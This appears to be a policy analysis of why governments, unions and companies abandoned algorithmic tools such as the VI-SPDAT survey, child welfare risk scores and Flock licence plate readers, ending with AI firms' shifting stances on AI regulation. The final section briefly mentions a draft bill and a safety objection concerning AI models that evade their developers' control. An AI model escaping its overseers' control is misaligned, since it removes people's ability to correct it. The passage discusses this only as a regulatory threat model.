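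OrgCode stopped supporting the older versions in 2021, promised support for the newest one only until 2022, and had no plans to build a successor. The Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness's *Triage and Assessment Tools* warned that nobody had released a replacement for the whole set of surveys, which had separate versions for single adults, families and young people.

Some communities wrote their own tools. Much of Oregon got one in 2022, and researchers at Portland State University then tested it for bias (Portland State University's *Coordinated Entry Tool Assessment*). Others kept using the VI-SPDAT. Santa Clara County, California, listed a version for people leaving jail that was updated in January 2023, a few weeks after OrgCode's support was due to end (Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals*). In Los Angeles, the USC Center for AI in Society (2023) was still working out how to make the local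 versions fairer that November.

After OrgCode withdrew the VI-SPDAT, Denver's homelessness agency, MDHI, still announced training for staff on the tool. In the announcement, *How to Administer an Assessment for the Coordinated Entry Process*, MDHI acknowledged that researchers and the homelessness sector widely regarded the VI-SPDAT as racially inequitable. The agency could not change the questions because OrgCode owned them.

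There is no good count of how many communities still use the survey. The complaints would not be settled if they all stopped. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University argues that many of the alternatives have similar problems, because the process itself depends on asking people intrusive questions and ranking them by their answers.

### The teachers' union and value-added scores

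A value-added score estimates how much a teacher has raised pupils' test results. A simple version predicts each pupil's score from earlier ones and averages the differences between prediction and result. If a class of 25 was predicted to average 60 and averages 63, its teacher gets +3. But if pupils typically land 10 points above or below their predictions for reasons unrelated to the teacher, chance will typically move the class average by 10 ÷ √25, or 2 points. A score of +3 in one year is therefore weak evidence that the teacher is good.

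The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the two big American teachers' unions, had accepted value-added modelling (VAM) scores as one component of a teacher's evaluation. *Breaking News Weingarten Rejects VAM* (Ravitch, 2014) quotes a Politico report that the union's local affiliates had ratified contracts that relied on the scores. In January 2014 the union fully reversed its position when its president, Randi Weingarten, announced a campaign to end the use of the scores, with the slogan "VAM is a sham". *AFT's Weingarten Backtracks on Using Value-Added Measures for Evaluations* (Sawchuk, 2014) reported that she would also appeal to the federal education department, which favoured the scores.

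Weingarten had found the process "corrosive" because teachers could not tell from a score what they were doing badly or how to improve, according to Eduflack's *If Not VAM, Then What?* (2014). Errors in Washington, DC, finally turned her against it. In a column for the American Federation of Teachers, she wrote that at least 44 teachers there had received wrong scores and that the district had fired one of them.

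The errors explain the timing of the reversal fairly well, but the doubts were older. Scholars writing for the Economic Policy Institute had already called it unwise to base as much as half of a teacher's evaluation on test scores, though they thought value-added methods were fairer than cruder comparisons. The union also had an obvious interest in reversing its position, because by 2014 members were losing their jobs over scores it had accepted as one part of a negotiated package.

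After the AFT changed its mind, it could campaign and bargain, but it could not repeal the state laws that required test-based evaluation. Many states had passed those laws to compete for money from Race to the Top, a federal grant programme. Sheri Lederman, a teacher, brought her own case against her rating, and in 2016 a New York judge threw the rating out as "arbitrary and capricious". Weingarten celebrated the ruling in a letter to members, but the education historian Diane Ravitch insisted that the unions had not done the research for the case (Ravitch (2016), in *Randi and Sheri on Sheri's Victory in New York*).

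Congress made the larger change in December 2015, when the Every Student Succeeds Act stopped the federal government from dictating how states evaluate teachers. Some states then dropped their requirement to use test results, but many kept it. Nearly a decade after Race to the Top began, Ravitch wrote that most states were stuck with the laws they had passed to win its money, and quoted two education researchers who considered the model obsolete. The union's reversal may have helped weaken political support for the mandates, but they stayed in place in many states for years afterward.

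### Oregon drops its child welfare tool

Eleven screeners at Oregon's child abuse hotline began using a prediction tool in December 2018. For each child named in a report, the tool gave two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated how likely the child was to be the subject, within two years, of another report that needed investigating, and the other how likely the child was to be taken into care. The Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* describes a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial differences in the tool's mistakes. Screeners saw the scores but made the decision themselves.

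Oregon had taken the idea for its tool from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In spring 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of the county's tool, which WHYY carried as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. It reported new research from Carnegie Mellon University showing that, in its early years, the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. On 19 May, weeks after the story, Oregon told its staff that it would stop using its own tool at the end of June.

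Bad publicity appears to have led Oregon's Department of Human Services to drop an AI tool that helped decide child abuse cases. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, noted how closely the decision followed their investigation. They also quoted Oregon Senator Ron Wyden, who had questioned the department about racial bias after the story. The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied any connection. He told Willamette Week (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use*, 2022) that the state had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process.

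Sunderland's account is well supported. According to the Oregon Department of Human Services' *Oregon Child Abuse Hotline Annual Report 2024*, the state had been working since 2020 with the nonprofit Evident Change on a different system, Structured Decision Making. A draft of the new manual, Evident Change's *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), is dated November 2021, about five months before the investigation appeared, so officials could not have written it in response. The investigation may still have affected when they announced the change and how much they talked about equity.

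The new system is closer to a checklist than a forecast. Screeners use detailed definitions to mark which kinds of abuse or neglect a report alleges, and any mark leads to an investigation unless an exception applies. A family's history matters much less, though a fourth consecutive report about the same household triggers an investigation if a child there is under five.

Sunderland said that the old scores could not be incorporated into this process. That explanation is not entirely convincing, since a screener could look at a checklist and a score together. Oregon probably decided that it no longer wanted the score, but it dropped the tool without calling it biased or wrong.

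The old tool was due to stop on 30 June, and the annual report dates its replacement to August, so screeners may have spent some weeks with neither. By 2024 the state had six working groups revising the replacement.

### Why Allegheny kept its tool

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The tool searches county records and rates each report of possible neglect from 1 to 20. By default, the county investigates reports with the highest scores if a child under 16 lives in the home, and does not investigate reports that score 12 or below if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults, and the staff who investigate families never see the score.

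The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defended the tool by citing research by Rittenhouse and others that compared decisions before and after its introduction. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom screeners sent for investigation fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated cases, the gap in removals from home fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. In a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, a similar tool halved the racial gap in investigations.

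These results seem to contradict the press investigation because, as in the pretrial dispute, the two sides measured different things. The critics judged the tool's own recommendations, citing an estimate that the tool acting alone would have sent two-thirds of Black children for investigation, against about half of other children. The county compared its staff's decisions with and without the tool. Both can be right if staff decisions were previously more unequal than the tool's recommendations, or if staff override the tool in the right cases.

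Screeners did override the tool, disagreeing with its scores about a third of the time. When a fault caused the system to show some wrong scores in the first year, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on the screen. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman 2026) found much the same attitude in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to fit a score. They did not object to the algorithm in principle. Workers' willingness to disregard the scores makes such a tool less dangerous than its critics fear, but it also limits how much good the tool can do.

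Families have had less reason to be reassured. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes a couple, both with disabilities, who wondered whether the county had removed their baby partly because of their disabilities. Parents and their lawyers cannot see the scores, so they cannot check.

Allegheny County had also considered the kind of system that Oregon chose, and thought it was worse. Its 2024 review cites a Californian comparison of a predictive model with a Structured Decision Making risk assessment, which is a checklist. Each method identified the 7% of children at highest risk. Of those the model identified, 74.9% were later placed in foster care, compared with 50.3% of those the checklist identified. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because foster care is the agency's own decision as well as a sign of danger. The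 Californian checklist also differed from the one Oregon's hotline adopted. Still, the comparison gave the county a serious reason to prefer its own tool.

The county also had no earlier tool to go back to. Before 2016, screeners searched the records themselves, and by the county's account they investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels come from the tool's own model, so the figures can't prove the old decisions were bad, but they help explain why the county saw removal as a step backwards. The county's page on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool still describes it as in use.

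### How much does a substitute matter?

The kidney societies and Oregon had replacements to offer their users, and the old tools were replaced. OrgCode and the AFT either had no replacement or could not get anyone to accept one, so their old tools stayed in use. Authority also affected how widely a replacement was adopted. About two-thirds of laboratories had followed a professional recommendation to use the new kidney equation by 2023, while the transplant network could set a date for every centre to switch. A single department oversees Oregon's hotline and could switch everyone at once.

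Allegheny and Hennepin County show the limits of this explanation. Allegheny had full authority over its tool and knew of a substitute that many states use, but kept its own tool. A substitute is only useful to someone who thinks it is at least as good. Hennepin's committees gave up the VI-SPDAT before they had a replacement, so a local body can drop a tool without a substitute if it dislikes the tool enough and will tolerate some disorder.

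The kind of substitute probably matters as much as whether one exists. The new kidney equation used the same blood test, units and treatment thresholds as the old one. Oregon's substitute required about two years of preparation, new definitions and retrained staff. A court that wants to give up a pretrial score is closer to Oregon's position, and it may also need new laws if it wants to release most people without any prediction.

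## What triggered the reversals, and how fast did they spread?

The availability of a good substitute helps explain whether a tool disappears, but not why its supporters turned against it when they did. Two research teams have looked for patterns across dozens of cases. They describe well what preceded each decision, but can't establish with much confidence what caused it.

### Why governments cancelled 61 systems

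Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab did most of their research between February and September 2020. They found their 61 cases by asking experts for examples and searching news coverage and official documents. Of these, 33 were in North America, 10 in the UK, 11 elsewhere in Europe and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half were in policing and law. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people.

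They recorded every factor that seemed to have contributed to each decision:

| Factor | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
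| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

These add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, and some tend to occur together. Almost every critical government review, for example, coincided with critical press coverage. Perhaps campaigners or journalists often expose a problem, officials investigate, and the government then announces that the system doesn't work. In that case the campaign would be the trigger and ineffectiveness the justification. Something like this happened in Los Angeles, where activists asked for a review in which the police could not show that PredPol reduced crime.

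Nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action" were city councils passing bans, so only about ten involved a lawsuit or formal complaint.

The table probably overstates the importance of publicity, because the researchers found many of their cases through the press. A police department that quietly stopped opening its crime forecasts would have been hard to find. The researchers also finished collecting cases a few months after the 2020 protests, and 16 of the 61 cases were government agencies giving up facial recognition.

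### How campaigns unfold

Johnson and colleagues studied campaigns against algorithms, including some that failed. In the second half of 2023 they searched three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts and chose 40 campaigns, 16 of them outside the United States. They built a timeline for each and compared them to see what came before a decision and what seemed to speed it up. In 24 of the 40 cases, the algorithm had been abandoned.

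They divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. One example is Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States. Discovery came when activists posted that Tessa was giving harmful advice, shortly after the association had fired its hotline staff. In the diagnosis phase, critics gather evidence by testing a system or finding out how its owners designed it. They spread their criticism in the dissemination phase, and users' exchanges with Tessa went viral. Dialogue began with a vice-president of the association accusing a critic of lying and then retracting the accusation. The association decided to drop the chatbot.

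The "death" phase covers what happens afterwards, such as compensation or a review of past decisions. Most owners did not reopen past decisions, so the American transplant network was unusual in restoring lost waiting time to Black kidney patients. Because a campaign can skip phases or return to earlier ones, the scheme is useful for describing campaigns but much less so for predicting their course.

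Johnson and colleagues also identified seven factors that affected whether an algorithm fell and how long it took:

1. **Users or subjects.** Owners gave up consumer products faster than tools that organisations used on people who might not know about them.
2. **Value proposition.** Critics could campaign against a purpose, such as cutting spending on care, once the owner had stated it openly.
3. **Dependencies.** It is easier to switch off a chatbot than a formula on which a whole benefits system relies.
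4. **Public notice.** Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public found out.
5. **Access.** Outsiders can audit a product they can query, but not one that only a caseworker sees.
6. **Visibility of criticism.** Press coverage and viral posts made owners more likely to respond.
7. **Oversight and law.** It matters whether policymakers are willing to write new rules, and who is liable for harm.

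OrgCode faced the third factor when it wanted to retire its homelessness survey. The sixth factor is harder to assess because the databases would not include a campaign that nobody had heard of.

Cases that courts or regulators had to settle took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people on Medicaid spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut their clients' care. New laws against a type of tool worked faster than lawsuits under existing laws. But some of the delay probably has little to do with the courts, because owners willing to give up a tool usually do so before a case gets that far, and judges see the most stubborn ones.

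Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one user dropped it, so the total of 24 abandoned systems is weak evidence of how many users leave once the first one does. PredPol counts as abandoned, even though leaked data showed 18 places still receiving its forecasts nine months after Los Angeles stopped.

A timeline can also mislead about causes. Oregon dropped its child welfare tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, and Johnson and colleagues cite this as an example of what press coverage can do. But the state had a draft manual for the tool's replacement about five months before the story appeared. Internal planning is often harder to date than a news story, so a history based on public documents will tend to give journalists too much credit.

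### Thirteen reversals compared

The table below covers 13 reversals and exits, including the clearest ones. The waiting time starts with the first known public objection from an ally or a member of the same body. An asterisk means it starts instead with criticism or a revelation from outside. The next follower is the next organisation known to have given up the same kind of tool or policy, whether or not it was copying.

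| Who and when | Main trigger | Wait before reversal | Next follower | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers, value-added scores, January 2014 | New evidence of errors | Unclear | None found | Yes, at least to 2016 |
| ACLU of California, SB 10, August 2018 | Changed terms | Under a month | Same month | Mostly; one affiliate was neutral in 2020 |
| Five defence groups, pretrial tools, March 2019 | Pressure from allies, new evidence | 20 months | 11 months | Apparently |
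| Chicago police, list of people at risk, November 2019 | Budget | About 3 years* | 5 months | Unknown |
| Pretrial Justice Institute, pretrial tools, February 2020 | Pressure from allies, new evidence | 31 months | None found | Yes |
| Los Angeles police, PredPol, April 2020 | Budget | About 2 years* | 2 months | Yes |
| IBM, facial recognition, June 2020 | Shock | Over 2 years* | 2 days | Partly |
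| Amazon, police use of facial recognition, June 2020 | Shock | About 2 years* | 1 day | Yes |
| Santa Cruz council, predictive policing, June 2020 | Shock | 5 months | Same month | Yes |
| OrgCode, homelessness survey, December 2020 | New evidence | About 1 year* | By 2022 | Yes |
| New Orleans council, facial recognition, December 2020 | New evidence of secret use | 1 month* | By July 2021 | No; 19 months |
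| Kidney societies, race adjustment, 2021 | New evidence, available substitute | About 2 years | Within months | Yes |
| Oregon, child welfare tool, June 2022 | Available substitute | No earlier objection found | None found | Yes, at least to 2024 |

Law doesn't appear as a trigger because court-ordered exits don't count as reversals. Several entries are debatable. For example, the wait for the defence groups starts in July 2017, when Human Rights Watch began advising against the tools. If the starting point were the civil rights statement of July 2018 instead, the wait would be 8 months for the defence groups and 19 months for the Pretrial Justice Institute.

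Most of the reversals took one to three years. The ACLU of California moved much faster, probably because the legislature had replaced the bill it supported with a different one, so nobody had to persuade it to change its views. Santa Cruz could also act fairly quickly because its police had already stopped using the software.

The gap before the next follower varies much more, from a day to almost a year, and in several cases no one followed. The shortest gaps came in June 2020, when many organisations were reacting to the same events. The defence groups and the Pretrial Justice Institute had much the same allies and heard much the same arguments, but they changed position 11 months apart, and most courts didn't follow either.

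Thirteen cases are too few to show which triggers produce lasting reversals. IBM, Amazon and Santa Cruz all acted during the same protests, and only IBM has since partly undone its decision. New Orleans lifted its ban after murders rose. That repeal reflects later events more than the council's reasons for passing the ban.

### Why a small difference can stop a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model helps explain why some reversals spread and others don't. Each organisation has a threshold, which is the number of others that must reverse their support before it will.

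Suppose ten organisations have doubts about a tool. The first will drop it whatever the others do, so its threshold is 0. The second will drop it once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. When the first organisation drops the tool, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have dropped it.

If the second organisation's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first organisation still moves. But the second and third are now both waiting for two others to move, and only one has, so the reversal spreads no further.

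The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, and nine of the ten organisations have the same threshold as before. Yet only one organisation drops the tool, instead of all ten. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly conclude that the first group hated the tool and the second was happy with it.

A shock can restart the process. If it lowers every threshold in the stalled group by one, the second and third organisations will each move after one other has, and the total will go from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 9 and finally 10. The shock only needs to get the second and third moving, not convince all ten.

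The model leaves out a lot, including that organisations pay more attention to some peers than to others, and nobody can observe a threshold in advance. It is still a good reason not to read too much into a single reversal, or into a long period without another.

### Did the companies copy each other in June 2020?

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited facial recognition within four days of each other. They may have been copying one another or all reacting to the protests over George Floyd's death.

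The three companies acted within a four-day span. If each had picked a day at random from the 30 days after Floyd's death, they would have landed that close together only about 4% of the time, so they probably didn't choose their dates independently. But this doesn't prove that they imitated each other, because the police reform bill that reached Congress on 8 June could have prompted several companies to act in the same week.

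The evidence of imitation is better in Microsoft's case, because critics used IBM's and Amazon's announcements to press it to act. But none of the three had followed Axon's example in 2019, so another company's example was evidently not enough while there was little public pressure.

Most likely, the protests made all three companies willing to stop selling facial recognition to police, and IBM's letter then influenced when the other two did so. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to police throughout. A company whose main product is facial recognition may keep selling it to police no matter how many competitors stop.

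### The cancellation of Flock contracts

A much larger wave of reversals began in 2025. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells cameras that read licence plates and record each vehicle's make, model and colour. Police can search data from their own cameras and from a national network. Michigan Public (2026) reports that police praise the readers for finding stolen cars and suspects, and that the readers helped locate the body of the suspect in the December 2025 Brown University shooting.

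The first trigger was reporting by 404 Media and local news outlets that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration agency, was getting camera records through Flock's network. Official audits then found more problems. According to the City of Berkeley (2026), its police discovered in July 2025 that outside agencies had searched Berkeley's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection). A month later, an Illinois state audit found that Flock had broken state law by giving CBP access to data.

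In Mountain View, California, a statewide search feature had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since their installation, without the city's knowledge. More than 250 agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches. The police chief shut off all the cameras on 2 February 2026, saying he no longer had confidence in the vendor, and the council ended the contract 22 days later.

These cities reversed their support partly because of new evidence and partly because the terms had changed. They thought they had bought a local tool that they controlled, but found that they were contributing to a much larger system. Flock says that cities control their own sharing settings. It also made changes for its Californian customers, including switching off national searches and filtering out searches related to immigration. Fortune (2026) reports that Santa Cruz ended its contract anyway. By then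 the problem was whether the city trusted the company, which better filters did little to address.

There were also complaints about police misuse and mistakes. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony charges over misuse of Flock data, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). A Los Angeles audit alleged that in two months the city's police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen.

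### How many places left?

The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, lists 284 cancellations up to 22 October 2026. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier, so most of its entries should count as real exits. They are spread very unevenly over time:

| Period | Cancellations |
|---|---|
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 57 |
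| July 2026 | 22 |
| August 2026 | 86 |
| September 2026 | 89 |
| 1–22 October 2026 | 30 |

Other counts roughly agree. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites an ACLU figure of more than 55 localities in the year to July. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker*, which also includes suspensions and uses approximate dates, had recorded 214 places since 2021 by the end of August, 90 of them in August.

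None of these lists is exact. The institute's list includes Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice each, and omits Fort Wayne, Indiana, where the city council voted 8–0 in late August to stop using the readers (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*).

Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki replied that new city partnerships had outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The company also says that more than 5,000 communities use its products, so the institute's 284 cancellations would equal less than 6% of that number.

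The ten-to-one ratio deserves some scepticism. Flock did not say how many customers it had added, and most of the entries on the institute's list are early terminations, which a count of nonrenewals might leave out. Terlecki also gave the figure before the 89 cancellations in September. Still, Flock was quite possibly growing during the worst month in its history, which anyone who read only the lists of cancellations would miss. Under Johnson and colleagues' rule, Flock's network would count as abandoned from the day the first city dropped it.

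### Who stayed

Los Angeles shows that an announced exit may not be final. The police said in July that they would not renew their contract with Flock because its terms gave the company ownership of the data, but in September they were still negotiating. They objected to the contract's terms, so better terms might be enough to keep them as a customer.

After news that officers in the area had abused the system, Atlanta's mayor ordered a 30-day review in August but did not cancel. Denver dropped Flock and then gave a plate-reader contract to Axon in March 2026, according to breached.company (2026). It only changed supplier, so it doesn't count as a reversal. Englewood, also in Colorado, had the same choice, but it cancelled Flock and turned down Axon's cameras too. The city of Newburgh cancelled, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh kept its cameras.

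### Imitation or shock?

Two Republican governors acted against plate readers at the end of August. On 28 August, Greg Abbott of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways. Several Florida sheriffs then gave up the cameras even on roads where they were still allowed.

The governors' orders are a clear common shock, but they came too late to have started the surge. By August 30, Secure Justice had already counted 90 exits for the month, and only about a dozen entries on the institute's list mention the orders or lost state money.

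Some places were clearly influenced by others, though not always in the same way. Springfield, Oregon, probably learned from neighbouring Eugene, since it cancelled after revelations there. The police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, said that Flock's conduct towards other municipalities had "greatly diminished" his trust. Five law enforcement agencies around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, announced their exits in a joint statement, so what the institute lists as five cancellations looks more like one decision.

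Richmond, Virginia, had a more practical reason. Its mayor said the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. When one place leaves, the others can no longer search its cameras, so the product gets a little worse for those who stay. This fits Granovetter's model well, because the tool's value depends directly on how many others have left. By contrast, a pretrial risk score's accuracy in one county doesn't change when another county stops using it.

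The movement also spread across party lines. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, both ended their contracts on 26 August. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that where people drive was "none of the government's damn business". Statements like this probably made it safer for conservative sheriffs to end their contracts, much as trusted insiders had once made it safe for conservatives to support prison reform.

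Cancellations ran at about four a month for a year, then jumped to 22 and then to 86. This pattern is consistent with a cascade, especially since no single event was comparable to the killing of George Floyd. But national coverage of police misuse also increased over the summer, and hundreds of people protested at Flock's annual conference in Atlanta in mid-August. If residents everywhere were reading the same stories, their councils could have acted at the same time without copying each other. The evidence for imitation is better here than for the companies in 2020, but it doesn't rule out a shared cause.

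Cancellations seem to have slowed in October, from about three a day to fewer than one and a half, though some of the drop may just be a delay in adding new cases. Large cities were still dropping Flock. McWhinney's *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (2026) reports that a San Diego committee voted unanimously on 21 October to advance a proposal to cancel the city's contract. In November, *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), from the campaign site DeFlock The USA, reported that the full council had then voted unanimously to shut off the cameras. In early December, the city council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would let its contract expire on the 25th (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026).

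It is too early to say whether these exits will last. Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers, and El Paso now requires council approval for new ones. Most of the others seem only to have ended a contract, so a new police chief or council could sign another without repealing anything.

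## Who has changed position on AI regulation since 2023?

It is harder to tell whether an organisation has changed its position on AI regulation than whether a city has given up its licence plate readers. Most of the organisations involved support or oppose laws, not products, and they can drop one bill while backing another. A company that once asked for federal licensing and now fights state rules may have reversed its position, or it may have wanted a single federal regulator all along.

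Much of the fight is over preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and that Congress has not enacted preemption.

### The groups and their money

In *The AI factions*, written after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Gage (2026) sorted the people fighting over AI policy into six groups. Gage runs the Higher Ground Institute, a nonprofit linked to Higher Ground Labs, which funds technology for Democratic and progressive campaigns. Some of the labels reflect that standpoint. "Tech Right", for example, covers a network that spends to support candidates from both parties and gets much of its money from the president of OpenAI and his wife.

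Three of the six groups spent money on the elections:

| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Right (Leading the Future) | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One federal law that overrides the states | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| AI Safety (Public First) | Anthropic, $40 million; its chief executive and researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
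| AI Populists (Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together) | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | All their targets lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz run the venture capital firm a16z. The teachers' unions include the AFT, which turned against value-added scores in 2014. The other three groups are critics of AI's harms to civil rights, Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies, and pragmatists who work on the text of bills.

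AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates, spent $72.3 million. The Tech Right, which opposes state regulation, spent $27.9 million, and the other two groups outspent it with a combined $44.4 million. These figures include only the spending for or against candidates that the committees declared to the federal election regulator. In the South Carolina Senate race, the Tech Right declared $3.2 million, but the press reported that it spent $4.8 million.

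Most of the money went into the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on them. That included $21.3 million spent on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and who lost his primary. By late October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although its latest reports showed $34 million in hand. In the Intercept analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Sledge linked the change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

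Public First overstated the results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway, including several whom Public First supported. The AI Populists' record of "11 for 11" is weak evidence for the same reason, and it counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both of their committees targeted him. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, is harder to attribute to Democratic gains.

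Voters were clearer about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, and went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres shaped key races. But people may object to a data centre because of their electricity bill or water supply, which doesn't mean they support a particular AI safety law.

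The losses haven't changed the donors' positions so far. Leading the Future kept more than $20 million unspent and says it is committed to a "multi-cycle effort".

### OpenAI: from licensing to preemption

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and give it the power to revoke licences.

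By August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that such rules should come from the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for one federal agency rather than fifty state ones.

OpenAI's positions in 2025 are harder to reconcile with the earlier testimony. In March it proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. In May Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". A licence is a form of government approval, so this was a full reversal on licensing within two years. The proposal on state laws was not a reversal, because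 OpenAI had not previously supported them.

When OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, it risked little because no licensing bill was close to passing. By 2025, states were writing real rules, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap model, and a president who opposed regulation had taken office. Each of these gave OpenAI a reason to want fewer rules, but public statements don't show which mattered most.

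OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its super PACs as backed by OpenAI and a16z and says they aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The OpenAI-linked money, $25 million, came from the Brockmans rather than the company. It is still fairly good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want, because a company's president is unlikely to spend that much opposing its policy.

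In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders joined those of Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in calling for slower AI development, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). This may not be the start of a return to the 2023 position, because the companies disagreed that month over a Massachusetts proposal. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big companies over it. OpenAI may want all developers to slow down but not want a state to check that they do.

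### Anthropic and the leaked bill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mostly moved towards supporting regulation since 2023. In July 2024 it asked California state senator Scott Wiener to weaken his AI safety bill, SB 1047, mainly by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it.

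Anthropic was never against building advanced AI, but its requests for regulation grew. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote to the White House in support of strengthening American "dominance and leadership" in the technology. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "the right place to start is with transparency legislation". By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic was asking for independent evaluation and for government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". In an accompanying essay of the same name, Amodei argued that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. Anthropic (2026) was less certain in the full framework, saying it was "more confident about some parts of this framework than others".

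On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

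Safety advocates had three main objections:

1. **The bar for blocking a model.** The government would have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. With a model that can escape control, it might be too late by then.
2. **The evaluators.** They would need no licence, and could take money from the companies they assess.
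3. **Preemption.** The bill would override some state laws, possibly including stronger ones that states have yet to write.

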